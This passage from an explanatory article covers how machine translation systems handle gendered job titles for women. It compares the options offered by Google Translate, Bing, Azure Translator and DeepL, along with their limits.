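Some people also defend masculine titles for women, including women who choose one for themselves. A system has good reason to respect a particular woman's choice, but that choice is a poor reason to use the masculine for all women, since most have expressed no such preference and readers of the translation may take them for men.

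Using each person's preferred title avoids most of these objections, but somebody has to find out what it is. That is realistic for a professional biography or a company's staff directory. For a news report that mentions dozens of people, the system needs a default. When the source identifies someone as a woman, the feminine title has the advantage of preserving that information.

### What commercial systems offer

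The large companies have mostly chosen to offer alternatives or settings and have left the decision to the user.

| Service | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | feminine and masculine versions side by side | single words in several languages, short phrases and sentences in fewer |
| Bing | feminine and masculine versions side by side | from English into Spanish, French and Italian |
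| Azure Translator | a gender setting for developers | only with translation by a language model |
| DeepL Clarify | questions to the user about gender and other ambiguities | English and German |
| DeepL for developers | written instructions, which can request neutral job titles | the system applies them passage by passage |

Google says the paired versions don't work with every Google Translate option. When the system can find only one version but others are possible, it can display a message that gender-specific translations are limited, which at least warns the user that the gender may be a guess.

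Microsoft introduced paired translations for whole sentences in 2023, announcing them in *Bing's gendered translations tackle bias in translation*. An example from that March in *Bing Search* translates "our lawyer" as both "nuestra abogada" and "nuestro abogado".

The gender setting in Azure became generally available in June 2026. It works only if the customer chooses a language model, such as GPT-5.1, over Azure's standard translation system. Microsoft charges for language-model translation by input and output tokens instead of source characters. Each request is also limited to 50 passages instead of 1,000, and each passage to a tenth of the usual maximum length. Microsoft advises customers to keep high-volume work on the standard system where appropriate, so the setting may never apply to much of the text Azure translates.

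DeepL offers Clarify to subscribers, but its *Clarify* page lists only English and German, so the feature wouldn't prompt the user about the teacher in a Spanish translation. Developers can instead write up to ten instructions of at most 300 characters each. DeepL's *Learn how to create effective custom instructions to customize your translation behavior* includes a sample instruction to use gender-neutral role titles "where available" in the target language. In the running example, this leaves it unclear how to translate the engineer's title, since Spanish has "docente" for the teacher but nothing as simple for the engineer. DeepL warns that instructions are unreliable for changes that depend on seeing the whole text, which may include keeping one teacher's title consistent throughout.
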